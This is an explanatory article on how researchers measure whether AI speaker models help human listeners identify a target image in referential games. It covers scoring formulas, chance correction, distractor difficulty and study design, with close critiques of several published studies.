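# Measuring whether AI agents communicate successfully with humans: listener accuracy in referential games

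## What is a referential game, and what is listener accuracy?

A referential game is a task in which one player, the speaker, describes one item in a set, and another player, the listener, tries to pick out that item. Psychologists have used such games since the 1960s to study how people make themselves understood. AI researchers now often have a model play the speaker and a person play the listener, and measure listener accuracy, which is the share of rounds in which the person picks the right item.

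In one trial of a referential game, a person and a model receive the same four photographs, which software has picked so that they tend to resemble one another. The model is told to describe photograph C and writes a short description. The person reads it and clicks on a photograph, and the screen then shows which one the model was describing. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) ran games of this kind with a speaker model they had trained from Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google.

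The photograph the speaker has to describe is the target. Only the speaker knows which photograph that is. The other three are distractors, and all four make up the candidate set, which papers also call the context or the pool. The words the speaker uses to single out the target are a referring expression. Psychologists often call the speaker the director and the listener the matcher.

A listener who ignores the description and picks uniformly at random from *k* candidates will be right 1/*k* of the time on average. This chance level is 25% for four photographs and 8.33% for twelve abstract figures, so the same accuracy means different things in different games. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution* (2025) reports that people picked the target 90.0% of the time in a game with three colour patches, where the chance level is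 33.3%.

### Computing the score

Listener accuracy is the number of trials in which the listener picks the target, divided by the number of trials. In symbols:

A = (1/N) · Σ 1[lᵢ = cᵢ]

N is the number of trials, cᵢ is the target in trial *i*, and lᵢ is the listener's pick. The bracket is worth 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not. Here are ten invented trials with the candidates A to D:

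| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | B | D | A | C | B | A | D | C | A | D |
| Listener's pick | B | D | C | C | B | A | B | C | C | D |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The listener was right seven times, so the accuracy is 7/10, or 70%. Someone clicking at random would average 2.5 correct answers in ten trials, and would get seven or more right in only about one run out of 285. With so few trials, though, a single click changes the score by ten percentage points. The table also shows a pattern that the average hides, which is that the listener mistook A for C in two of the three misses.

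Published scores use variations of this formula. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) had people hear a description and click anywhere on a photograph. A click was correct if it fell inside a box around the target object. This game has no numbered list of candidates, and the chance that a random click succeeds is about equal to the box's share of the picture. They also collected three clicks for each description and counted it as successful if at least two landed in the box. Descriptions from Molmo-7B, a small open vision-language model (one that takes images and text as input and produces text), succeeded 75.2% of the time, and human-written ones 92.5%. A majority rule like this usually raises the score. If each of three listeners independently had an 80% chance of being right, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time.

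### Where the design comes from

The experimental game goes back to the psychologist Robert Krauss and his colleagues. In 1964, Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found that people who repeatedly refer to the same figure shorten their phrase for it, but only if the listener can reply.

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) developed the version of the task that most later work is based on. Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same twelve cards showing tangram figures, which are abstract silhouettes made up of seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order. The other, the matcher, had to put their own cards in the same order by talking with the director. Eight pairs did this six times each, which gave 576 placements. Directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Matchers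 misplaced 2% of the figures.

That 2% can't be read as a score for a one-shot game, in which the listener hears a single description and can't reply, because the pairs could talk until both were satisfied. Each card the matcher placed also left fewer cards to confuse with the next one, so by the twelfth position the director had almost nothing left to explain. Because nearly everyone succeeded in the end, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs learned more from the number of words and turns than from the errors. In the first round of a later tangram game run by Robert Hawkins, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, accuracy was about 80% for listeners who talked back and 77% for listeners who stayed silent, according to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026).

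Computer scientists studied the speaker's half of the game under the name referring expression generation. Early programs received a list of items with attributes such as type, colour and size, rather than pictures, and had to choose which of the target's attributes to mention. Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter gave the problem its standard form in the 1990s. A set of attributes distinguishes the target if every attribute is true of the target and, for each distractor, at least one is false, which a program can check without a listener.

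Later work used photographs and again included a listener. *ReferItGame* (Kazemzadeh, Ordonez and colleagues, 2014) introduced a two-player web game. The first player saw a photograph with one object outlined in red and typed a description of that object. The second player saw the photograph without the outline, read the description and clicked on an object. If the click landed on the right object, both players earned points and swapped roles. The game produced 130,525 successful descriptions of 96,654 objects. The team used the clicks for quality control and left failed descriptions out of its analysis. A collection filtered this way contains only descriptions that at least one listener resolved, so human speakers look slightly better than they are when a machine is compared with them.

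### Why researchers score the listener's choice

Comparing a machine's description with one a person wrote for the same target takes less work than testing it on a listener, but it can give a higher score to a description that doesn't identify the target. Suppose the target is a red mug with white spots and the distractor is a red mug without spots. A person has described the target as "the red mug with spots", one program writes "the red mug", and another writes "the spotted one". "The red mug" will score higher on a measure that counts shared words, since all three of its words occur in the person's description, while "the spotted one" shares only "the". Both descriptions are true of the target, but only "the spotted one" rules out the distractor, so a listener who reads "the red mug" can only guess.

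The same thing happened with photographs in one of the games that Vaduguru and colleagues ran. The word "kites" did not distinguish two of the images, and over the course of the game their model settled on a description without it.

Belz and Gatt (2008), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, tested whether similarity to human wording predicts how well people find the target. They used descriptions of furniture and people generated by 15 systems that had entered a shared competition. They scored the descriptions with several similarity measures, including BLEU, a machine translation metric based on how many word sequences two texts share. They also ran two experiments, each with 30 participants and 2,250 trials, in which people read a description and clicked on a picture. They recorded errors and the time people took.

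No similarity score correlated significantly with the error rate. The system that scored highest on BLEU and on most of the other similarity measures also had the highest error rate in the first experiment, 15.33%. Belz and Gatt concluded that researchers should be cautious about treating human-like wording as a sign of quality.

That evidence is weaker for accuracy than it looks, because error rates did not differ significantly between the systems in either experiment. Each system had about 150 trials per experiment, and in the second one the best system led to two wrong clicks and the worst to eleven. If the 15 systems are about equally easy to understand, no measure can rank them on that. The evidence for speed is stronger. Reading and identification times did differ between systems, and the similarity scores did not predict those either, except for one that was related to reading time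 in the wrong direction, with people taking longer to read the output of systems that scored better on it.

Every description from every system in the experiments met Dale and Reiter's condition, since its attributes together fitted only the target. People still clicked on the wrong picture in 1% to 15% of trials, depending on the system and the experiment.

Asking people to rate descriptions also has a drawback, since ratings may miss differences between systems. Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024), in *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, discuss a study in which human judges could not tell the output of advanced neural models from that of a simple rule-based system. They suspect this happened because the judges were asked only to give ratings.

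*Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2015) makes the general case for reference as a test by contrasting it with image captioning, where a system writes a sentence about a whole picture. A picture has countless valid captions, and there is no principled way to say that one is better than another. A referring expression is meant to let a listener identify a particular object, so researchers can count how often it succeeds. The outcome of each trial is objective, but the count also depends on who is listening and what else is in the picture.

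### Speakers that take the listener into account

A context-blind speaker describes the target as if nothing else were there, so it might call the spotted mug "a red mug." A listener-aware speaker predicts how a listener would interpret each possible description and prefers those that lead the listener to the target.

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, put this idea into a short piece of mathematics. It begins with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. On hearing a word that is true of |w| objects, this listener gives each of them a probability of 1/|w|. The speaker then chooses among the words that are true of the target in proportion to that number, so words that fit fewer objects come up more often:

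P(w | target) = (1/|w|) / Σ (1/|w′|)

The sum runs over all the words true of the target. Suppose that "red" and "spotted" are the only words available for the two mugs. "Red" fits both mugs and scores 1/2, and "spotted" fits one and scores 1. A speaker who means the spotted mug will therefore choose "spotted" with probability 2/3 and "red" with probability 1/3. A speaker who means the plain mug can only say "red".

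A real listener can reason backwards from this. When she hears "red", she can work out that a speaker would say it with probability 1/3 for the spotted mug and 1 for the plain one. If she thought both mugs equally likely beforehand, the spotted mug now has a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), which is 1/4. It is less likely because someone who meant it would probably have called it spotted. So when a context-blind speaker says "red" and means the spotted mug, this listener does worse than the 50% she would get by guessing. A true but ambiguous description can mislead a listener who assumes that the speaker chose it with care.

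To test whether people behave this way, Frank and Goodman recruited 745 participants online and showed each of them three objects that differed in features such as colour and shape. Some participants bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and others bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". A third group was told only that the speaker had used a word they did not know, and their bets on which object it referred to measured how much each object stood out on its own. The formula's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98. Combined with the third group's bets, they correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99. Many of those predictions were trivial, because a word that is false of an object rules it out. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation for listeners fell to 0.87, which is still high. The study covered only single words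 and three simple objects, so it supports the principle but does not show how well it applies to whole sentences about photographs.

The unknown-word group also matters for the chance level. Chance accuracy is 1/*k* only if guessers choose each object equally often, and people do not if one object catches the eye. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, describe a 1983 experiment that shows how strongly this can affect the interpretation of a vague description. A student handed passers-by a photograph of four kinds of flowers and asked them to describe the colour of "this flower", which could have meant any of the four. When one flower was slightly more prominent than the rest, 55% of people described it straight away. When none was, only 15% described a flower without asking which one he meant.

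Mao and colleagues built a listener-aware speaker for photographs. Their baseline was context-blind: they trained it to make the human description as probable as possible given the object, written p(S | R, I) for a sentence S, a region R and an image I. For the full model they turned the probability around and rewarded sentences from which the region could be recovered:

p(R | S, I) = p(S | R, I) / Σ p(S | R′, I)

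The sum is over the candidate regions in the image, including the target. A sentence that fits a neighbouring object equally well makes the denominator larger and so gets a lower score. For one picture of two cats, the baseline produced "a cat laying on a bed", which did not identify which cat was meant, while the full model produced "a cat laying on the left".

The full model also outperformed the baseline. Over 1,000 objects, human judges rated its descriptions as good as or better than a person's in 20.4% of cases, against 15.9% for the baseline. Mao and colleagues then tested whether each model could find the object from its own description. On their own test set, when the model had to choose among the correct outlines of the objects, the full model succeeded 81.1% of the time and the baseline 76.9%. With human-written descriptions, the full model succeeded only 60.6% of the time. Mao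 and colleagues offered two explanations: the generated sentences were shorter, and a model might interpret its own wording, including its mistakes, better than anyone else's. When the team collected its data, people checked the human-written descriptions by clicking on the objects described. The judges of the machine's descriptions saw the object already marked, so they did not have to find it from the description.

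## How is a study with human listeners run?

To test a speaker model on people, a researcher has to choose the targets, prompt the model, recruit listeners and decide how they will answer. Some of these choices can shift listener accuracy by ten points or more even if the model stays the same. The September 2026 study by Wright and Suhr is a good example because they published most of its details.

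One study compared ten speakers: Molmo-7B as released, eight versions of it that the researchers had trained further, and the people who wrote the descriptions in the original datasets. Each speaker described 800 objects in one-shot games, and three listeners clicked in response to each description, giving 2,400 clicks per speaker.

### Choosing the targets

Wright and Suhr took 200 objects from each of four test sets. Two of the sets come from RefCOCO, a widely used collection of photographs with human-written descriptions. The targets are all people in one of these sets, and none are people in the other. The other two sets come from RefOI, which Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*. Photographs in one RefOI set contain several objects of the target's kind, while those in the other contain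 only one.

Ma and colleagues built RefOI partly because a model may already have been trained on the RefCOCO pictures, which come from COCO, a photograph collection that developers often use for training. RefOI takes its 1,485 pictures from a different collection, and half of its targets are kinds of objects that COCO does not label. The models did worse on these. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the descriptions, listeners found 63.3% of the targets that were kinds of objects COCO labels and 56.3% of the others. The two figures were within half a percentage point of each other when people wrote the descriptions.

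For training, Wright and Suhr used only objects that took up 1% to 30% of the picture, because larger ones are trivial to describe and smaller ones are hard to see.

In games with separate pictures, researchers also have to vary which picture in a set is the target. If they pick a target first and then look for distractors that resemble it, the target will tend to have the most in common with the other pictures, and an observant listener could start choosing it without reading the description. In *ShapeGlot*, Achlioptas, Fan and colleagues (2019) guarded against such biases in a game with sets of three chairs by using every chair in a set as the target in at least four games.

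### What the speaker sees

Researchers have to show the model which object to describe. Wright and Suhr drew a red box around the target on the speaker's copy of the photograph, but not on the listener's. The models sometimes mentioned the box in their descriptions, which didn't help the listener. Molmo-7B often began by mentioning it, and one of the trained speakers described a bowl as "highlighted by a red box".

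The wording of the prompt can matter even more. Ma and colleagues wrote ten versions of a default prompt, which asks for a description that singles out the object, and ten of a brief prompt, which also asks the model to be as concise as possible. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.8% with the default prompt and 51.7% with the brief one. Of two open models, LLaVA-13B was well ahead of CogVLM-Grounding with the default prompt (46.4% to 26.7%) but slightly behind with the brief one (32.5% to 33.5%). Wright and Suhr used the brief prompts, so their 75.2% for Molmo-7B might have been different with the default ones.

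### Hiding positions and labels

If both players see the pictures in the same order, the speaker can just say "the one on the left", and the game no longer tests whether the speaker can describe the picture. Achlioptas and colleagues scrambled the three chairs separately for each player, so speakers had to talk about shape. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) did the same with ten tangrams in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*.

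When the same images return, a listener can remember where the target was last time, so Vaduguru and colleagues reshuffled the images after every trial. They had a similar problem with the machine listener they used in training. Each image kept the same letter, so the model could have repeated the letter that went with a similar earlier description without looking at the images. To prevent this, they showed it the images a second time, in a new order, just before each guess.

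Candidates can't be shuffled when they are objects in one photograph, because their positions are part of the scene. One person in the human-written data described a target simply as "bowl on bottom left". Position is an easy and reliable clue in such games, which is one reason not to compare their scores directly with scores from games that use separate pictures.

### Assigning descriptions to listeners

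A listener who sees the same candidate set twice can use what they learned from the first description to interpret the second. Random assignment does not prevent such repeats. With 800 photographs and ten speakers, there are 8,000 descriptions to judge, and if each session drew 40 of them at random, about 59% of sessions would include at least one photograph twice.

The usual remedy is to divide the images into blocks and rotate the speakers across groups of listeners. With three speakers, A, B and C, it looks like this:

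| Listeners | Images 1–10 | Images 11–20 | Images 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Each listener sees no image more than once and hears all three speakers, and every speaker describes every image. If one group of listeners is more careful than another, all three speakers benefit equally.

Vaduguru and colleagues used a simpler version in which each listener played one game with their main model and one with a baseline model, in random order and with different images. To hide which model was which, they called the speakers the blue, yellow and orange robots.

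### Recruitment, practice, checks and pay

Most recent studies recruit participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Vaduguru and colleagues admitted only fluent English speakers in the United States with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They paid about $12 an hour, plus four cents for each correct trial. Ji and colleagues gave a qualification quiz before their 45-minute game and paid $7 plus a bonus of up to $2.10. Wright and Suhr paid $2 for a session that lasted 6.1 minutes on average.

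Listeners who click at random pull every speaker's score towards chance, so researchers mix in easy questions and discard the answers of people who fail them. For example, *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), which did not use a referential game, gave each participant 45 test questions and seven checks that were as easy as the researchers could make them. Three checks served as practice, with a tick or a cross after each answer, and the other four were unannounced. People who passed all seven got 99.3% of the equally easy test questions right, so the checks did pick out people who were paying attention. The researchers also paid those who failed.

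Wright and Suhr used human-written descriptions as checks in five of the 40 trials in each session. A listener who got all five right without asking to see the text earned an extra $0.50. They excluded the 118 of 751 people who got fewer than four right.

This filter can inflate the human score, because the check trials use human-written descriptions, which are also the standard against which the study measures its models. If listeners can each resolve 85% of these descriptions, about one in six will fail the check by bad luck, and those who pass will average 90.6% on the five trials. The human score of 92.5% probably includes the check trials, and if so, the filter has raised it. Separate, easier checks would have avoided this.

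Exclusions can favour human speakers in other ways too. Vaduguru and colleagues dropped one tangram game because the human speaker had sent uninformative messages and the listener had scored at chance. That is understandable, but only 12 games with human speakers remained, so keeping the game would have noticeably lowered the human average.

Wright and Suhr give two totals for the participants they kept, 586 in their ethics statement and 633 in their description of the experiment. The larger number fits the design better, since nine machine speakers with 800 descriptions each and three clicks per description require 21,600 clicks. At 35 machine descriptions per session, 633 people could provide about 22,200 clicks, while 586 could provide only about 20,500.

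### How the listener answers

In the simplest format, listeners pick one of several pictures. For objects in photographs, researchers can draw boxes around the candidates and ask listeners to choose one, as the five raters did in *Multi-modal Instruction Tuned LLMs with Fine-grained Visual Perception* (2024). Researchers can also ask listeners to rank all the candidates, which records near misses, or let them click anywhere in the image.

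Some published "human evaluations" don't test whether a listener can find the target. In *Whether you can locate or not?* (2023), evaluators saw the photograph with the target already boxed and judged whether the description would let someone find it without ambiguity. The best system scored 92.2% on the RefCOCO set of people. Someone who knows the answer can easily overlook another object that fits the description, so such scores don't measure listener accuracy, even though they look the same in a table.

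Researchers must also decide whether listeners may decline to guess. Ma and colleagues let them click an object, report that they could not find it, or report that several objects matched. For GPT-4o's descriptions under the default prompt, listeners clicked correctly in 59.8% of trials, clicked wrongly in 12.0%, reported several matches in 24.0% and reported no match in 4.2%. If listeners had been forced to choose between two plausible objects whenever they reported several matches, they would have been right in about half of those trials, and GPT-4o's score would have been about 72%.

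Unlike Ma and colleagues, Wright and Suhr told listeners to make their best guess and accepted a click anywhere in the box around the target, not only on the object itself. Both differences raise Wright and Suhr's scores. On the RefOI photographs with several similar objects, Molmo-7B scored 62.8% in their study, and GPT-4o with a brief prompt scored 37.4% in the study by Ma and colleagues. Because the procedures differed, these scores are not good evidence that the smaller model is the better speaker.

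Wright and Suhr also had a speech synthesiser read each description aloud. Listeners could click more than once, but only the last click counted, and the trial could not end until the audio had finished. After that, they could press a button to see the text. They did so in 3% to 5% of trials for most speakers but in 9% for one trained speaker, which had learned to put extra spaces in its text, sometimes in the middle of a word. The synthesiser read these badly, which made the speaker harder to understand aloud. A reader might have understood the same text easily.

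### Whether listeners get feedback

Feedback keeps listeners interested, but if they see the right answer after every trial, they also learn how this speaker uses words. Accuracy on later trials then reflects both the speaker's performance and the listener's learning.

Vaduguru and colleagues wanted to study that learning, so they showed the target after each guess. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), people read old conversations about 12 tangrams and guessed which figure each was about. They were told whether they were right, but not which figure was correct after a wrong guess. Ji and colleagues gave pairs full feedback while they practised together, then had them describe other tangrams in single messages, with no replies and no feedback.

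Ji and colleagues also designed their study to distinguish learning about particular items from general practice. Five tangrams were targets in every round of the practice phase, and five were targets only once. Accuracy rose over the rounds for the repeated tangrams, but the others did not show the same gain, so getting used to the game could not explain the improvement.

Wright and Suhr don't mention any feedback during their sessions. Withholding feedback makes sense in a one-shot game because the order of the trials then matters less.

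### Chance, a context-blind speaker and human descriptions

To interpret listener accuracy, readers need to know the chance level, which is how often listeners would find the target without a usable description. When listeners click on a photograph, the target box's share of the picture gives only a rough estimate of chance, because people aim at objects rather than clicking at random. Wright and Suhr do not report a chance level. Researchers could measure it directly by playing listeners a description of some other picture and counting how often they still hit the target.

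Listeners might often find the target without a description in the RefOI photographs where it is the only object of its kind, since it may be the one obvious thing to click on. On these photographs, Molmo-7B scored 88.3% with descriptions that averaged 15.6 words, and one of the trained speakers scored the same with descriptions that averaged two words.

A context-blind speaker shows how well a listener can do with a plain description of the target. If a similar speaker that sees the distractors scores higher, the difference comes from taking them into account. When the target and distractors are separate pictures, a context-blind speaker is easy to make by giving the model only the target. Achlioptas and colleagues did this with chairs. With a machine as the listener, their context-blind speaker scored 64.0%, and the same kind of model scored 76.6% when it could see all three chairs. Chance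 was 33.3%, so most of the better speaker's gain over chance required no comparison between chairs.

Achlioptas and colleagues had human listeners hear descriptions from two speakers that both saw all three chairs. One speaker wrote a description directly, and listeners picked the correct chair 68.3% of the time. The other generated several descriptions and chose the one that its internal model of a listener rated clearest, and accuracy was 78.7%. Because both speakers saw all three chairs, the 10.4-point difference measures only the benefit of choosing descriptions with a listener in mind. Achlioptas and colleagues call the direct speaker "literal", but other papers use that word for a context-blind speaker, and this study did not test one on people.

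Wright and Suhr did not test a context-blind speaker, meaning one that sees only the target. Molmo-7B always received the whole photograph, so its score reflects any use it made of the other objects. The nearest equivalent to a context-blind speaker would be to crop the photograph to the target and ask the model to describe the crop.

Human-written descriptions show how well the task can be done with the same pictures and listeners. In RefOI photographs with several similar objects, people found only 84.8% of the targets from these descriptions. A model that scores 75% on that set is therefore about ten points behind people, not 25 points short of what is possible. The standard can also differ between spoken and written descriptions. Ma and colleagues found that listeners resolved 92.2% of people's spoken descriptions and 89.3% of their written ones.

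A comparison of human and machine speakers works best if the same listeners judge both under the same conditions. Wright and Suhr did this by mixing human-written descriptions into every session. Vaduguru and colleagues recruited separate groups, so differences between the listeners could partly explain any difference they found between human and machine speakers. Researchers can also check the scores by including descriptions they know to be good or bad. In *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019), crowd workers picked colours from descriptions in several quality categories. If scores did not rise with quality in such a test, researchers would have little reason to trust them for new speakers.

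### What Wright and Suhr found

Speaker models are usually rewarded when a machine listener picks the right object from their description. Wright and Suhr also wanted to reward where the listener looks along the way. Using recordings of people's eye movements as they listened to descriptions, they trained a model to predict where a listener would look after each word, then used this simulated listener to train the speaker. One version of the speaker earned a reward if the predicted gaze landed on the target at any point. Another earned a reward for each word that brought the gaze closer to the target and lost some for each word that led it away. For comparison, they also trained a speaker in the usual way.

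The results below are for human listeners, averaged over the four test sets. Time to target is the time from the start of the audio to a correct click.

| Speaker | Listener accuracy | Average words | Time to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B, no further training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.22 s |
| Gaze-trained, reward for any look at the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.04 s |
| Gaze-trained, reward for each step closer | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.13 s |
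| Trained only on a machine listener's success | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.79 s |
| Human-written descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.87 s |

Wright and Suhr report a cut to 4.0 words and a rise to 80.0% accuracy in the same sentence of their abstract. Both are improvements, but they came from different speakers. The speaker that averaged 4.0 words was about as accurate as the original model, and the one that reached 80.0% used 9.5 words. The most accurate machine speaker learned only from success and used more words than the model it started from.

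Molmo-7B scored 17.3 points below the human-written descriptions. The best gaze-trained speaker closed 4.8 points (28%) of that gap, and the success-trained speaker closed 10.8 (62%). With 800 descriptions per speaker, the 95% margin on a difference between two speakers is roughly four points either way, so the 4.8-point gain is probably real but could be quite small. Wright and Suhr describe scoring by majority vote, but the scores seem to be averages over single clicks. Majority votes on 200 descriptions can only give multiples of 0.5%, and the human-written descriptions scored 95.67% on one set, which is 574 correct clicks out of 600.

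The averages also hide where the gain came from:

| Test set | Molmo-7B | Best gaze-trained | Success-trained | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, people | 84.2% | 87.8% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| RefCOCO, other objects | 65.5% | 77.3% | 83.7% | 96.2% |
| RefOI, several similar objects | 62.8% | 65.8% | 74.7% | 84.8% |
| RefOI, one object of its kind | 88.3% | 89.0% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

More than 60% of the gaze-trained speaker's improvement comes from the RefCOCO objects that are not people. The speaker gained three points on the RefOI photographs with several similar objects, a set Ma and colleagues designed to test whether speakers can tell them apart. That gain is within the noise for 200 descriptions.

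It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on gaze. In a test with a machine listener, Wright and Suhr gave the success-trained speaker a small penalty for each word. Its descriptions shrank to 9.5 words, and its accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 61.1%. The best gaze-trained speaker scored 51.8% with the same listener at a similar length. A version of Molmo-7B trained on about 90 human-written descriptions scored 60.3% with 3.3 words. Neither the length-penalized speaker nor this version of Molmo-7B was tested with human listeners, so they may do less well with people, but both are much simpler than gaze training and would have been natural comparisons to include.

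Molmo-7B is a small open model from September 2024, and the study tested no leading commercial model as a speaker. The scores therefore show what further training does for a model of that size, but not how well the strongest models of 2026 would do in the same game. Wright and Suhr also tried their method on two other small models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and PaliGemma-3B, again with a machine listener. The gains were uneven, and LLaVA's accuracy fell from 28.3% to 20.5% when it was trained with the reward for each step closer. They attribute this to training settings they had tuned for Molmo.

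## How does the choice of distractors change the score?

Listener accuracy depends on both the speaker and the candidate set, and the choice of distractors determines much of the score. For example, when Wright and Suhr's listeners used descriptions from Molmo-7B, they found 88.3% of the targets that were the only object of their kind, but 62.8% of those that were not.

### The same speaker on easy and hard pairs

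*Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) measured this effect in a small, well-controlled game. The listener saw two cartoon scenes and a description, and chose the scene that matched. The data listed every object in every scene, so Andreas and Klein measured difficulty by counting the objects that appeared in one scene but not the other.

Their speaker combines two small neural networks, which they trained on ordinary captions that people had written for single scenes. One is a context-blind captioner. The other is a model listener, which takes a caption and two scenes and gives each scene a probability of being the one described. To describe a target, the speaker works in three steps:

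1. It draws 100 captions at random from the captioner.
2. It scores each caption, mainly by the probability that the model listener would pick the target.
3. It keeps the caption with the highest score.

The full score for a caption *d* is

score(d) = S(d)^λ · L(d)^(1−λ)

L(d) is the probability that the model listener picks the target, and S(d) is the probability that the captioner would write *d*. Without S(d), the speaker could choose odd sentences that work on the model listener but mean little to a person. Andreas and Klein set λ to 0.02, at which people rated the captions 4.8 out of 5 for fluency, the same as the captioner's own. Larger values made the captions more generic. For one pair of scenes, the speaker produced "a hamburger on the ground" with λ at 0 and "the airplane is in the sky" with λ at 0.2.

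The captioner never learned to compare scenes, so the speaker's whole advantage comes from choosing well among the captioner's captions. On the pairs that Andreas and Klein used for development, accuracy was 66% when the speaker sampled one caption, 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

For the final test, crowd workers judged 200 ordinary pairs of scenes, which had up to four differences, and 200 hard pairs, which had exactly one. With the listener-aware speaker, they chose the right scene in 81% of the ordinary pairs and 68% of the hard ones. With the captioner alone, the figures were 64% and 53%. Guessing would have given 50%.

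The development pairs show the effect of difficulty in finer steps:

| Differences between the scenes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-blind speaker | 50% | 66% | 70% | 78% | 66% |
| Listener-aware speaker | 64% | 86% | 88% | 94% | 83% |

The listener-aware speaker is better in every column. But the context-blind speaker's 78% on pairs with four differences is higher than the listener-aware speaker's 64% on pairs with one. If two research groups had each tested one of these speakers on their own pairs, readers comparing the papers could easily have wrongly concluded that the context-blind speaker was better.

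The 83% also depends on the mix of pairs. It is the plain average of the four columns, so each level of difficulty seems to have made up a quarter of the test. The same speaker would have scored 64% on a test with only one-difference pairs and 94% on one with only four-difference pairs.

Each column is a small sample. All the scores are even numbers, which is consistent with 50 pairs per column and one judgement per pair. With 50 judgements, the 95% margin on a score of 64% is about 13 points either way. The same speaker scored 73% on a separate development set of 200 hard pairs, which also had one difference each. The gap between one difference and four is real, but the steps between two, three and four could partly be noise. The networks date from 2016, so the figures are useful for the pattern but not as a guide to what current speakers can do.

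### Correcting for chance

An accuracy of 81% means less when the listener chooses between two scenes than when there are ten. A common correction rescales the score so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1:

corrected accuracy = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here *a* is the listener accuracy and *k* the number of candidates. The formula comes from a simple model in which the listener knows the target in a share *p* of the trials and, in the rest, guesses at random among all *k* candidates with equal probability. Her accuracy is then a = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for *p* gives the formula.

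The listener-aware speaker's corrected score on ordinary pairs is (0.81 − 0.5)/0.5, or 62%. On hard pairs, its score falls from 68% to 36% after correction. The context-blind speaker's score falls from 64% to 28% on ordinary pairs and from 53% to 6% on hard pairs. Its captions therefore gave listeners almost no help on the hard pairs, which is difficult to see from the raw scores of 68% and 53%. Because the correction doubles every distance from 50%, it also doubles the margin of error. With 200 pairs, the range around the 6% runs from about −8% to 20%, so listeners given those captions may have done no better than guessing.

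The model behind the formula assumes that a listener either knows the answer or has no idea, which is often false. If the choices are two photographs of dogs and two of cats, and the speaker always says "a dog" or "a cat", listeners will be right half the time, and the corrected score is 33%. That suggests they knew the answer in a third of the trials, when in fact they could narrow it down to two photographs in every trial.

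The formula also assumes that listeners who guess are equally likely to choose each option. If the targets tend to stand out, the measured accuracy of listeners without a useful description should replace 1/*k*. If such listeners chose the right scene 60% of the time, an accuracy of 81% would correct to about 53% instead of 62%.

Corrected scores can fall below zero when a description points listeners towards a distractor. A negative score is meaningful if the sample is large enough, so researchers shouldn't round it up to zero.

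The most common mistake is comparing corrected scores from different games. The formula adjusts for the number of candidates but not for how similar they are, and nine unrelated photographs can be easier to rule out than one that closely resembles the target. A speaker who scores 68% on Andreas and Klein's hard pairs (36% corrected) could still be better than one who scores 90% in a game with ten random photographs (89% corrected).

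### Random and same-category distractors

The simplest method is to draw distractors at random from a large collection. This avoids having to decide what counts as similar, but most of the resulting sets are easy because a single noun is usually enough to identify the target.

*ReferentialGym* (2020), which describes a software framework for training artificial agents on these games, contrasts sampling distractors uniformly with sampling ones that occur with the target in the world. With the second method, a goat is more likely to appear with a sheep and a cow than with a bike or an eggplant. Such distractors made the game significantly harder for agents to learn.

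Random distractors can also be poor training material. Andreas and Klein tried to replace their listener-aware speaker's three-step procedure with a faster network that wrote captions directly. They trained it on captions the speaker had produced for random pairs. The network averaged 69% on the development pairs, barely above the context-blind captioner's 66%, and 44% on pairs with one difference. They suggested that the network was too simple to imitate the procedure, or that random pairs were usually so easy that training on their captions did little to teach it to compare the images.

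A stricter method takes all the candidates from one category, as Achlioptas and colleagues did with chairs. The category noun then fits every candidate, so the speaker has to mention something else. This still doesn't control difficulty, since a bar stool is easy to tell apart from two armchairs.

### Controlled differences

If the items are simple enough, researchers can directly control how different they are. *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) did this with colour patches. Pairs of people played 50-round games online. In each round, both players saw the same three patches, one described the target in a chat box, and the other clicked on a patch.

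Monroe and colleagues measured the distance between colours with a standard formula calibrated to human vision. They kept every pair at least 5 units apart so that people could see the difference, and used a threshold of 20 units to define three conditions. Each game mixed the conditions in equal numbers. After exclusions, the data covered 46,994 rounds from 948 games.

| Condition | Distances between the colours | Listener accuracy | Words per message |
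|---|---|---|---|
| Far | All more than 20 apart | 97% | 1.7 |
| Split | One distractor within 20 of the target, the other farther away | 90% | 2.7 |
| Close | All within 20 of one another | 83% | 3.3 |

Both the speakers and the listeners were human, so a model that scored 83% with close colours would be doing about as well as people. The same score in the far condition would be poor.

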